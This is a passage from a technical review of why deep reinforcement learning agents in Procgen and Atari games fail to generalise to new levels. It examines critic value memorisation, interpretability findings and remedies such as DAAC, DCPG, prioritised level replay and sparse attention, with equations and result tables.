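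None of these tasks is a Procgen or Atari game, but the TORCS result suggests a cause of failure that is easy to miss in games too. An agent can have adequate features and still fail because its reward encouraged a style of play that suited only the training levels.

### Which findings hold up

The effect of adding training levels is secure. A different action rule might shift the CoinRun scores, but it's hard to see how it could produce a rise of more than 30 percentage points on new levels. The result from the random-reward mazes is equally secure, because the agents could achieve their high training scores only by memorizing.

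The moved-coin result already includes the invisible coin as a reference point, which is better than the random floor. In Atari, the strongest cases are those where agents trained on the changed game played it well, as they did against Pong's lazy opponent. These agents are a more reliable control than the small human comparison.

The results most in need of re-measuring are rankings of methods in games where agents score near chance. Keshari found that after 25 million steps in Heist, IMPALA-CNN's gap was 1.06 points larger than the multi-scale network's with sampled actions ($p < 0.001$). But neither network was distinguishable from random play on new levels, so the comparison is weak evidence about which one generalises better. Maze results need the same check because PPO scores 5.6 there, barely above the 5 that an agent gets without seeing the screen. ExpGen's 7.4 in Heist is far enough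 above chance that its advantage, which came from deliberate exploration at test time, is probably real.

Measuring how much of the Procgen gap comes from appearance, layout or enemy behaviour would require new experiments, because the original benchmark never varied these separately. The failure itself isn't in doubt. In Heist, agents trained for 25 million steps scored nearly twice as much as random play on their training levels but no better than random play on new ones, so for that game, comparing scores with random play makes the failure look worse.

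## Whether memorising levels spoils what a network represents

When an agent does well on its training levels and badly on new ones, its network may be computing sound features but attaching memorised moves to them, or the features themselves may depend on which level the agent is playing. Both faults produce the same scores, so researchers have had to look inside the networks to tell them apart. Their results suggest that memorising levels can damage the features, largely because of the critic.

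### Too much detail or too little

In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) divide an agent into an encoder, which turns the picture into features, and an output head, which turns the features into actions. An over-specific representation contains what the agent needs but also irrelevant details, such as the background of a particular level. The head may then treat two equivalent situations as unrelated. An under-specific representation leaves out something the agent needs and keeps only a cue that happened to be enough in training.

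To tell these apart, they split the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return. If $J(\rho, \pi)$ is the return of encoder $\rho$ with head $\pi$, the two parts are

$$R_{\text{rec}} = \max_{\rho',\pi'} J(\rho',\pi') - \max_{\pi'} J(\rho,\pi'), \qquad R_{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi'} J(\rho,\pi') - J(\rho,\pi).$$

Recognition regret, $R_{\text{rec}}$, is the value the agent would lose even with the best possible head for its features. Decision regret, $R_{\text{dec}}$, is the additional value it loses because of its actual head. In a toy example with three states, the best possible value is 4.263. An encoder that guesses the state at random 10% of the time lowers this to 3.992, and a head that acts at random 10% of the time lowers it further, to 3.680. The recognition regret is therefore 0.271 and the decision regret 0.312.

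Hüyük and colleagues estimate the two parts of an agent's regret in a new environment by freezing its encoder and retraining only its head there. The resulting improvement is the decision regret. Any remaining shortfall from an agent trained there from scratch is the recognition regret. High decision regret suggests that the representation is over-specific, and high recognition regret suggests that it is under-specific.

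They tried this in small mazes where the agent fetches a key and opens a locked door. In training, the colour of the key and door showed where the door was (red for north, green for centre, blue for south), but in the test both were grey. They also altered Pong so that every game ran identically and ended at the first point, and added a bar that counted frames, so an agent could win by timing its moves from the bar. The table gives the regret in the test, where 1 is the maximum.

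| What the agent saw | Change in the test | Total | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, unaltered | Grey key and door | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Maze, false doors hiding the real one | Grey key and door | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Maze, colours hidden | Grey key and door | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pong, frame counter only | New starting point | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Pong, whole screen with counter | New starting point | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

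The agent that saw only the frame counter could not find the ball, so its features were under-specific. The agent in the last row also failed, but retraining its head fixed almost everything, so its features must have included the ball and paddles even though it had relied on the counter. A shortcut can therefore lie in how the head uses good features.

Hüyük and colleagues created most of these faults deliberately by filtering what the agents saw, so the examples show that the method works but not which faults are common in practice. The maze estimates varied a lot between runs. When they shrank the maze agent's representation to remove irrelevant detail, decision regret fell but recognition regret rose, and the agent generalised no better.

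### Objects inside a CoinRun agent

Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal features do, have examined a PPO agent trained on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, with a new level every episode. The agent failed on about one level in 200. Its actor and critic shared every layer except the last.

The researchers traced the critic's predictions back to a hidden layer with a method called attribution. Let $A$ be the layer's activity for one screen and $F$ the function that turns it into a predicted value. The contribution of each unit is the matching entry of

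$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, so they divide the prediction among the units, apart from a baseline. The researchers then grouped units that behaved alike and looked at the screens that activated each group most strongly.

The groups mostly matched objects in the game, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the predicted value and hazards lowered it. The method also explained some errors. In one, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall and the network misidentified it as a coin.

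Attribution alone can mislead, so the researchers tested it by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's activity that stands for buzzsaws, multiplying by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction before the next layer can use it. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised those failures from 0.16% to 4.69%. The network clearly used these features to play. It had other ways of detecting buzzsaws too, since making them completely invisible raised buzzsaw failures to 32.20%.

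They then trained agents on fixed sets of levels, two agents for each size of set. Two researchers judged whether each agent's features responded consistently to the same objects and affected the predicted value in a sensible way. The table shows averages across agents and judges.

| Training levels | Held-out levels solved | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
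| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents solved more than 99% of their training levels, so the difference between them doesn't come from how well they learned those levels. With 100 training levels, the predicted value rose smoothly through the level, as if the critic had memorised how many steps were left. The features behind this prediction responded to irrelevant background objects. This is direct evidence that training on few levels changes the network's representation as well as its choice of actions.

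To explain this pattern, the researchers proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features for some aspect of a game tend to form if and only if training varies that aspect enough. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the clearest features were for objects. But the game draws those objects with only a handful of images, and the network's earliest layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns. Even an agent that generalises almost perfectly may therefore recognise a buzzsaw by a few pixels, which works because every generated level uses the same artwork.

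The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and the comparison illustrative. Judging features is subjective, and individual ratings at 100 training levels ranged from 4% to 53%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the value rose, and the researchers stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear. Success on held-out levels also improved between 100 and 1,000 training levels with no increase in interpretable features, so the two don't always rise together.

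### Why a critic needs to recognise the level

Training encourages a critic to track how many steps are left in a level. Because of discounting, a distant coin in CoinRun is worth less than a near one, so an accurate prediction depends on how far away the coin is, even when it is still off the screen.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the problem using two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. The levels start in the same situation but have different backgrounds, and in both the agent should go right. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the starting values are about 9.76 and 9.51. To predict these values accurately, the network has to tell the levels apart, and the easiest way to do that is by the background, even though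 the correct action is the same in both.

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the value on level $i$ as

$$V_i = V_C + v_i,$$

where $V_C$ is the average value over all levels in which the agent could have seen the same thing, and $v_i$ is the part specific to this level. A critic that learned only $V_C$ would be right on average, but its training error would never reach zero. To reduce the error further, it has to learn $v_i$, which requires features that identify the level.

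Training the critic to reduce its errors makes the network's features distinguish one background from another. The actor shares those features, and on the training levels it can safely associate actions with them. On a new level, the background is unfamiliar or resembles that of a training level with a different layout, so the features mislead the actor. Memorising values can therefore produce a poor representation even if the actor never needed to memorise anything.

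Garcin and colleagues connect this to the generalisation gap through mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. They use a bound that Bertran and colleagues derived in 2020:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I},$$

where $n$ is the number of training levels, $I$ is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the training levels, and $D$ depends on the range of possible returns. An agent whose behaviour reveals nothing about which level it is on has no gap. The reverse doesn't follow, because the bound sets only an upper limit.

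Two sets of measurements fit the mechanism. In Ninja, Raileanu and Fergus found that the values predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during an episode, as expected if the predictions tracked the number of steps left. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow this pattern. The critic's error and the score on new levels also both rose with the number of training levels. The correlation between error and score is weak evidence on its own, since extra levels would make values harder to predict and improve generalisation even if neither affected the other.

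Garcin and colleagues kept the number of levels at 200 and compared agents across all 16 Procgen games and several ways of choosing the next level. Agents whose features contained more information about the level tended to have larger generalisation gaps and smaller critic errors. Fixing the number of levels makes this a better comparison, but the result is still only a correlation.

### Separating the actor from the critic

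If the critic spoils the actor's features, the simplest fix would be to give each its own network. Raileanu and Fergus reject this because earlier agents with two independent networks learned far less, even on their training levels. The actor's learning signal is sparse and noisy, and the actor seems to need the critic's steadier signal to learn useful features at all. Researchers have therefore tried to keep that benefit without the memorised values.

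*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) introduced one compromise, PPG, which extends PPO. The actor and critic have separate networks, and training alternates between two phases. In the first, both learn much as they do in PPO. In the second, the actor's network also learns to predict values from all the data collected since the last such phase, while a penalty discourages changes to its action probabilities. PPG was designed to speed up learning rather than improve generalisation, but the top two teams for generalisation in the 2020 Procgen competition both used versions of it, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

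Raileanu and Fergus go further with a method called DAAC, in which the actor's network never learns values. It learns to predict advantages instead. The actor maximises

$$J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a L_A,$$

where $J_\pi$ is PPO's usual objective, $S$ is the entropy bonus and $L_A$ is the error in predicted advantage. Going right in Ninja has roughly the same advantage in a short level as in a long one, so predicting it gives the network less reason to identify the level. A separate critic still learns values, and still memorises them, but it can't change the actor's features.

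The full method, IDAAC, also trains a second network to predict which of two screens came first in an episode, using only the actor's features. The actor's encoder is trained to make this prediction impossible, which removes information about how many steps are left. The scores below are relative to PPO, on all 16 games with 200 training levels.

| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
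| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC scored lower than PPG on training levels and higher on new ones, as expected if value learning helps training but harms generalisation. IDAAC's extra step made no clear difference, since scores vary by about six points between runs. Comparisons with two other agents on four games help to locate the cause. Both agents generalised worse than DAAC. One predicted advantages but still shared its network with the critic. The other had a separate critic, but its actor network predicted values instead of advantages.

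The ranking of DAAC above PPG is uncertain, however. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) reran both methods with the same settings for every game, whereas the published DAAC scores used different settings for each game. DAAC's score on held-out levels fell to 136.7, below PPG's 160.3. PPG deliberately puts value information into the actor's features, so keeping all such information out can't be the only way to generalise.

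### Values that don't carry over between states

Moon and colleagues measured memorisation in the critic more directly. Learning from one state changes the whole network, so it can also improve or worsen the prediction for another state. They call the relation stiffness and compute it from the gradients of the critic's error $L_V$ in states $s$ and $s'$:

$$\kappa(s,s') = \frac{\nabla L_V(s)^{\top}\, \nabla L_V(s')}{\lVert \nabla L_V(s) \rVert\, \lVert \nabla L_V(s') \rVert}.$$

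If the stiffness between two states is near 1, learning about one also improves the network's performance on the other. If it is near 0, learning about one has almost no effect on the other, and if it is below 0, performance on the other gets worse. A lookup table would have a stiffness of 0 between any two entries.

In four Procgen games, the stiffness of PPG's critic fell as the number of training levels rose to 200. Moon and colleagues conclude that value networks memorise more when they have more levels, because the same number of steps gives them less data on each. Raileanu and Fergus found less memorisation with more levels, but they compared training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels, whereas Moon and colleagues studied 200 or fewer. Memorisation may rise at first, because the critic has too little data on each level to find a pattern, and fall later, when there are too many levels to memorise.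 The return in CoinRun-Platforms similarly dipped on training sets of intermediate size.

The two teams also measured different things. A critic could identify every level and still learn something in one state that helps in another. Low stiffness might also just reflect variety, since 200 levels contain more unrelated situations than a handful do. Comparing two methods on the same number of levels avoids this problem, and Moon and colleagues made that comparison too.

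Their method, DCPG, uses a single network for actor and critic but trains the critic less often and on more data. Most of the time, only the actor learns, and a penalty limits changes to the predicted values. At longer intervals, the critic learns from all the data collected since its last update, while the actor's outputs stay almost fixed. DCPG's critic had higher stiffness than PPG's. On held-out levels, DCPG scored 184.5 relative to PPO, and 202.2 when also trained to recognise which actions and screens belong together.

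One game, BigFish, accounts for much of this lead. DCPG scored 23.1 there, against 3.4 for PPO. Without BigFish, the relative scores would be about 152 for DCPG, 139 for PPG and 116 for DAAC, so the order stays the same but the gains are smaller. In CoinRun, DCPG scored slightly less than PPO (8.5 against 8.8). Better training of the critic also did little for games where the agent has to search. DCPG scored only 5.7 in Maze and 3.3 in Heist, both close to what an agent can get without using the screen.

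DCPG also learned its training levels faster, so part of its gain doesn't come from better generalisation. To isolate the effect on features, Moon and colleagues added a second critic, trained as in PPG, to compute the advantages, so that the slower critic affected only the shared features. This version still beat PPG on new levels in the four games they tested, which is good evidence that the way a critic trains changes how well the actor's features generalise. It also means that sharing a network between the actor and critic isn't harmful in itself.

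The problem may also arise from temporal-difference learning itself, in which an agent learns from its own value estimate for the next state. DQN learns this way, and because it has no separate actor, all its features come from predicting values. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) found that Q-learning produces networks that memorise their training data much as a lookup table does. Ordinary supervised learning generalised better with the same data and the same final targets. The paper does not fully explain why.

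The value of a state can change abruptly from one screen to the next, for instance just before and after a reward. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) show theoretically that temporal-difference learning fits these abrupt changes early, which discourages the network from treating similar states alike. In games with frequent rewards, the trained networks generalised less between states than networks with random weights. Networks trained to improve a policy directly had this problem less. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a longer treatment, reports that updating such a network in one state has more effect on its choices in other states.

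Training a fresh network to imitate the finished agent's policy improved results on new Procgen levels. The fresh network learns which actions to take without learning values. This supports the idea that value learning changes the features in ways the policy doesn't require.

### What separate networks learn

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of PPO agent across Procgen: those with separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value, and those with one shared network for both. The table shows how much more or less information the separate networks' features contained than the shared network's.

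| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one screen to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

In the top row, separating the critic from the actor increases the critic's level information and reduces the actor's, as the critic mechanism predicts. But the actor loses only a fifth of its level information, so most of it doesn't depend on sharing features with the critic.

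Some of the level information in a network's representation may be harmless. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, where each level has its own mix of parts. The actor only needs to distinguish good parts from defective ones. The critic also needs the number of parts remaining, which is irrelevant to whether to accept the current one. If one level has more defective parts than another, even the actor's ideal features will contain some information about the level. Level information is therefore a warning sign of memorisation, but it doesn't prove it.

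The actor's value information rises even though the separate critic can't change the actor's features directly. The critic changes them indirectly, because the advantages it computes affect how the agent plays and therefore which parts of the game the actor sees. Garcin and colleagues found that the screens these agents visited contained more information about value, while the share of it that the actor's network extracted hardly changed.

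The evidence for using separate networks is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of separating them. Separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the benefit doesn't come from extra capacity. Two other results disagree with earlier work. Separating the networks in PPO alone improved scores on both training and new levels, although Raileanu and Fergus had dismissed this as unworkable. Predicting advantages, the central idea of DAAC, had no noticeable effect. Differences in settings could explain either disagreement, but no experiment has shown which differences are responsible.

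The same study suggests why PPG can train the actor's network on values and still generalise. Performance improved only when this training used large batches with data from many episodes. Varied data makes it easier to learn $V_C$, the part of value that holds across levels, and harder to memorise $v_i$. In Hüyük and colleagues' terms, learning values from varied data can give an agent features it needs without making them over-specific.

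### Telling the critic which level it is on

However, a more recent experiment improved performance on new levels by helping the critic to recognise levels. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the number of the level being played to the critic but not to the actor. In one version, the critic had a separate set of output weights for each level. In the other, the level number rescaled and shifted the features that the critic used. Across the 16 Procgen games, the average relative return on new levels rose by 40.8% with separate weights and 21.2% with rescaled and shifted features.

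Liu and colleagues explain the gain by the learning signal. Suppose two levels look the same. In the easy one, the better action earns 1 and the worse one 0.9, and in the hard one they earn 0.2 and 0. A critic that can't tell the levels apart will end up predicting about 0.6 for both. The worse action in the easy level then looks 0.3 better than expected, so the agent does it more. The better action in the hard level looks 0.4 worse than expected, so the agent does it less. In general, the advantage is off by $v_i$:

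$$A_{\text{shared}} = A_i + v_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage measured against the level's own value.

These errors cancel on average, and in simple models the agent reaches the best policy either way. But it learns from one sample at a time, and an update in the wrong direction changes what it tries next, so it can take much longer to reach that policy.

Raileanu and Fergus worry that the critic spoils the shared features by learning $v_i$. Liu and colleagues have almost the opposite worry, that the critic fails to learn $v_i$ and misleads the actor. Supplying the level number would help in both cases, because it makes the predictions more accurate and saves the network from having to identify the level from the picture.

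On Procgen the actor and critic shared a network, so the 40.8% could come from either effect. The team's test on BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, is clearer. The actor and critic had separate networks from the start, so the critic's features couldn't spoil the actor's. Giving the critic the level number still raised the average return on new terrain from 90.7 to 155.6 with rescaling and 190.4 with separate outputs. At least in that task, the better learning signal must have been responsible. When the team gave the level number to the actor as well, returns collapsed on both old and new terrain.

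The Procgen scores come from greedy agents on a mixture of easy and hard levels, so they aren't comparable with scores from other studies. In Heist, every version scored below 0.3 out of 10, so a relative improvement means little. The rise in BossFight from 4.4 to 9.0 is more convincing.

The experiments support the claim that memorising values can produce over-specific features. Interpretability work found level-specific features where the critic seemed to be counting steps, and changing the critic's training affected how well the actor generalised. But the experiments don't show how much of the Procgen gap arises this way. Some of the gain from separate or better-informed critics comes from faster learning, and actors keep most of their level information even when they have their own network.

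### Failures that memorised values can't explain

The agents' failure to collect the moved coin needs a different explanation. They had trained on 100,000 levels, and in the interpretability study most features were interpretable after training on that many. Poor features from memorising levels should therefore be a minor problem for these agents.

Networks trained on CoinRun can detect coins, since the interpretability researchers found a coin feature that raised the predicted value. But in the moved-coin study, the critic's predictions hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. The two studies used different networks and different versions of the game, which may account for the difference. Training could also produce either result, because a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or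 add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. All such combinations predict equally well until someone moves the coin.

This explanation doesn't fit the Pong shortcut either, because Pong doesn't have levels of different lengths for a critic to tell apart. The agents that failed against the lazy opponent had received exact object positions, so they were more like the agent that could see the ball but timed its moves by the frame counter.

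### An experiment to separate the causes

Freezing an encoder and retraining the head could show whether training on few Procgen levels spoils the features or only the decisions based on them. Hüyük and colleagues used this method only in mazes and altered Pong. The earlier Atari studies that retrained parts of a network used games with new rules, which the retrained part also had to learn. New levels from the same generator would avoid this problem because the rules stay the same.

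The experiment would train two groups of agents on the same 200 levels. Each agent's actor would share a network with one critic, while a second critic with its own network computed the advantages. In one group, the shared critic would also have to predict a random number permanently assigned to each level. This would force it to identify levels without changing the rewards or how the actor's advantages are computed. If that group did worse on held-out levels, value memorisation would be the cause.

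The next step would be to freeze both groups' encoders, retrain the heads on several thousand new levels, and test them on a third set. If a retrained head matched an agent trained from scratch on those levels, that would show that the encoder had kept everything necessary and that the original fault was in the decisions or the extra detail. If it fell well short, the encoder had lost something necessary. Retraining other heads on only 200 new levels would then distinguish bad decisions from excess detail. If those heads overfitted again, but heads on an encoder trained on 10,000 levels did not, the features would be making memorisation easy. An encoder with random weights should serve as a control, because a flexible head can learn a good deal from untrained features.

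## What the attempted remedies show about the cause

Attempts to make agents generalise better also test the explanations, though less directly. If agents fail because they memorise levels, making levels harder to memorise should raise their scores on new ones, and if they fail because they learn poor features, better features should do the same. But most remedies change several things at once, so a remedy can work for a different reason than its inventors intended.

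### Making levels harder to memorise

Cobbe and colleagues tried the standard methods of reducing overfitting in agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Without them, such agents solve about 80% of new levels. Both $\ell_2$ regularisation, which worked best with a weight penalty of $10^{-4}$, and dropout, which worked best with a 10% chance of switching off each unit, narrowed the generalisation gap. Agents with dropout learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million, but dropout still helped less than $\ell_2$ regularisation. Covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles also helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard average and spread.

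Adding randomness during training helped more than any of these. Sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one worked about as well as using a larger entropy bonus to keep its choices more varied. Both kinds of agent trained for 512 million steps, so the comparison with $\ell_2$ regularisation isn't quite even.

The most effective remedy in the study is also the hardest to interpret, because its success has several possible explanations. The memorisation view can explain it, because random actions keep pushing an agent off any route it has memorised. But the maze agents that Zhang and colleagues studied memorised their levels despite similar disturbances. Random actions also take an agent to parts of a level it would otherwise never visit, which is the aim of exploration methods such as EDE. And an agent whose choices stay varied is less likely to get stuck after a mistake.

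Agents trained with coloured patches, batch normalisation and $\ell_2$ regularisation together did only slightly better than agents trained with one of them. There was probably room for a larger gain, since agents trained on unlimited levels solve 98% of new ones. If each precaution had removed a separate cause of failure, the gains should have roughly added up. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the three may address similar causes.

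Prioritised level replay (PLR), a method from 2021, changes only how often each training level comes up. After the agent plays level $i$, PLR gives the level a score equal to the critic's average error over the $T$ steps of the episode:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| \hat{V}(s_t) - V_i(s_t) \right| .$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the critic's prediction and $V_i$ is the true value on that level, which PLR has to estimate from play. It then draws the next level from the mixture

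$$P = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_R ,$$

where $P_S$ favours levels with high scores and $P_R$ favours levels that the agent hasn't played recently, because their scores may be out of date.

Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) trains agents less often on levels where the critic's prediction error is low. The obvious reason is that agents have less left to learn there. Garcin and colleagues also argue that a critic can predict values almost perfectly only by recognising the level, so a very low error is a sign that the agent has begun to memorise.

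Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) trains agents more often on levels where they seem to have more left to learn. On all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each, it raised training scores slightly and scores on new levels by clearly more, so faster learning can't be the whole explanation for the improvement on new levels. Another sampler targeted memorisation directly. It used a classifier to measure how easily each level could be identified from the agent's features, and chose levels to keep that identification difficult. This narrowed the gap between training and new-level scores more than PLR did, but training scores fell so far that the agents did no better on new levels.

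PLR's improvement on new levels is better evidence for the memorisation view than the other sampler's small gap is. However, practising difficult levels might teach more general skills even if no agent memorised anything.

Reordering 200 levels adds no new content, so Garcin and colleagues also generated new levels. Their method, SSED, trains a generative model on the original levels and uses it to produce similar ones. In a navigation task, agents trained with SSED earned 1.25 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels. Other generators drifted towards different kinds of levels, and agents trained on those did worse at the original task. Extra levels seem to help only if they resemble the levels the agent will meet.

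### Changing the pictures or the features

Image augmentation shows the agent altered copies of its screen, such as shifted or recoloured ones. RAD (Laskin and colleagues, 2020) applies these changes during ordinary training. UCB-DrAC, by Raileanu and colleagues, learns which alteration suits each game and penalises the actor and critic for responding differently to a screen and its altered copy.

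Augmentation should improve scores on new levels whether agents memorise their training levels or depend on incidental colours or positions, so an improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. Augmentation should make those cues unreliable, but it also makes a level harder to recognise because the level looks different each time.

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* starts with a more specific diagnosis. When only the game's appearance changed, the features from a trained, frozen encoder moved mostly along directions in which they had already varied during training. In the paper's own platform game, the ten most variable of 256 directions contained 87.5% of the shift in the average features for background changes, 96.1% for moving distractors, and 85.2% for changes to the player's appearance. The same pattern appeared in five Procgen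 games.

Unfamiliar pictures therefore seem to give familiar features unfamiliar values that the part of the network that chooses actions hasn't learned to handle. In Hüyük and colleagues' terms, the failure is at least partly one of decision rather than recognition.

The remedy follows from the diagnosis:

1. The method records the features $z$ that the encoder computes from training screens.
2. It finds the directions $v_i$ along which those features vary most, and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. (This is a standard technique called principal component analysis.)
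3. During training, it adds noise along the top $q$ directions before the features reach the layers that choose actions:

$$\hat{z} = z + \sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\; \varepsilon_i\, v_i .$$

4. It recalculates the directions from time to time, because the encoder keeps learning.

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and $p_i$ sets the strength of the noise. At $p_i = 0.9$, the noise is nine-tenths as large as the features' usual variation in that direction. The agent has to learn actions that still work despite this noise.

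PPO with this noise outperformed ordinary PPO in all five Procgen games (BigFish, Dodgeball, Heist, Jumper and Plunder) and beat RAD in four of them. Another method, CTRL, was clearly better in Heist. The researchers chose the best noise strength and schedule for each game separately, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

The explanation also predicts that the remedy should fail when the features move in directions that hardly varied in training. Inverting all the colours, or changing the background, distractors and player together, moved the features in such directions, and the advantage over an agent without noise shrank.

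A control experiment is less convincing because the size of the noise may explain its result. Adding equal noise in every direction made agents perform worse than adding none, and the paper concludes that the choice of directions is what matters. But equal noise swamps the directions in which features barely vary. A fairer control would add the same amount of noise along randomly chosen directions.

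### Making networks less sensitive to position

Trumpp and colleagues built Impoola, the version of IMPALA-CNN that averages each feature over the whole screen. This averaging should make the agent less sensitive to where objects are, which should help if agents generalise badly because their actions depend on exact positions.

To measure this in BigFish, Trumpp and colleagues moved all the fish together by up to eight pixels in each direction while the background stayed still. The relative positions didn't change, so in most cases neither should the best action. The sensitivity score is the total change in the agent's action probabilities:

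$$s = \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x_{\text{shifted}}) \right| .$$

IMPALA-CNN's probabilities changed a great deal, while Impoola's stayed fairly stable. An intermediate design, which averages over each quarter of the screen separately, was more sensitive than Impoola. In games where the view doesn't follow the player, its scores on new levels fell between those of the other two networks. Scores on new levels thus improved as the design discarded more information about position, which is good evidence for the explanation.

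Impoola's advantage is smaller in games where the view follows the player, as the explanation predicts. In CoinRun and Ninja, the ordinary network even learned faster on easy levels, but Impoola ended up ahead on hard ones.

Some of Impoola's benefit is unrelated to memorisation, since it also did better when agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, with no fixed set to memorise. On hard levels, it improved training scores too. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that the averaging step may make training more stable because fewer units in one of the early layers become inactive. But inactive units are probably not the main problem, since a method that restarts them gave no improvement in the same tests.

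### Restricting what the network looks at

A more selective approach is to let the agent choose which parts of the screen to ignore. But the agent has to make this choice on new levels too, and a network that uses the whole screen to choose what to hide can overfit just as easily as one that uses the whole screen to choose an action.

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, tackle this problem with attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the screen draw information from other parts. It works as follows:

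1. Convolutional layers turn the screen into a grid of features, each labelled with its position.
2. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, the network computes a probability of keeping the link between them,

$$P(\text{keep}_{ij}) = \sigma\left(q_i \cdot k_j + \beta\right),$$

   where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are summaries of the two positions, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It then keeps or cuts the link at random with that probability.
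3. It repeats this over several layers and counts the paths $A$ that still lead from the screen to the chosen action.
4. Training adds a penalty,

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{A}{\mu}\right)^2\right],$$

   where $\mu$ is the largest possible number of paths. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalty pushes the network to use about one path in twenty.

In the first layer, the decision to cut a link depends only on two positions, so it should carry over to a new level better than a decision based on the whole screen. The table shows scores on training levels and then on new ones, for agents trained on 200 levels.

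| Game | Ordinary network | Attention | Attention with a pixel mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.7 → 2.4 | 14.4 → 11.3 | 15.8 → 12.0 | 26.5 → 21.6 |
| Dodgeball | 6.9 → 2.2 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 6.8 → 4.9 | 13.2 → 11.0 |
| Leaper | 4.1 → 3.7 | 9.7 → 8.9 | 9.0 → 8.4 | 9.8 → 9.1 |
| Heist | 7.4 → 2.0 | 6.5 → 2.6 | 5.5 → 2.7 | 8.4 → 4.1 |
| Maze | 9.3 → 4.7 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 9.8 → 5.4 |

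The method did best of the four on new levels in nine of the ten games that Horsch and colleagues tested. The exception was CoinRun, where the ordinary network was ahead by less than a tenth of a point. The differences between games also fit the rationale. Every degree of sparsity helped in Dodgeball, where an agent mostly needs to watch its immediate surroundings, but sparsity made little difference in Maze, where the right move can depend on almost any wall.

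Sparse attention had a wider gap between training scores and scores on new levels than ordinary attention in eight of the ten games, because training scores rose even more than scores on new levels. In Dodgeball, the gap grew from 1.5 to 2.3 points. The extra sparsity improved the agents' play, but most of the improvement already appeared on the training levels. This isn't what one would expect if sparsity mainly prevented overfitting.

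### Hiding the background

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) chose which parts of the screen the agent would see. Their method, OCCAM, draws a box around each object in an Atari game, blanks out everything else, and passes the result to an ordinary convolutional network. "Object masks" keep the objects' appearance, "binary masks" replace each object with a plain rectangle, and "planes" put each type of object in a separate layer. The table compares agents given these inputs with agents that see the whole screen and, in Pong, with agents that get only a list of the objects' properties.

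| Game | Whole screen | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 12.4 | −21.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 7,188 | |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 | |
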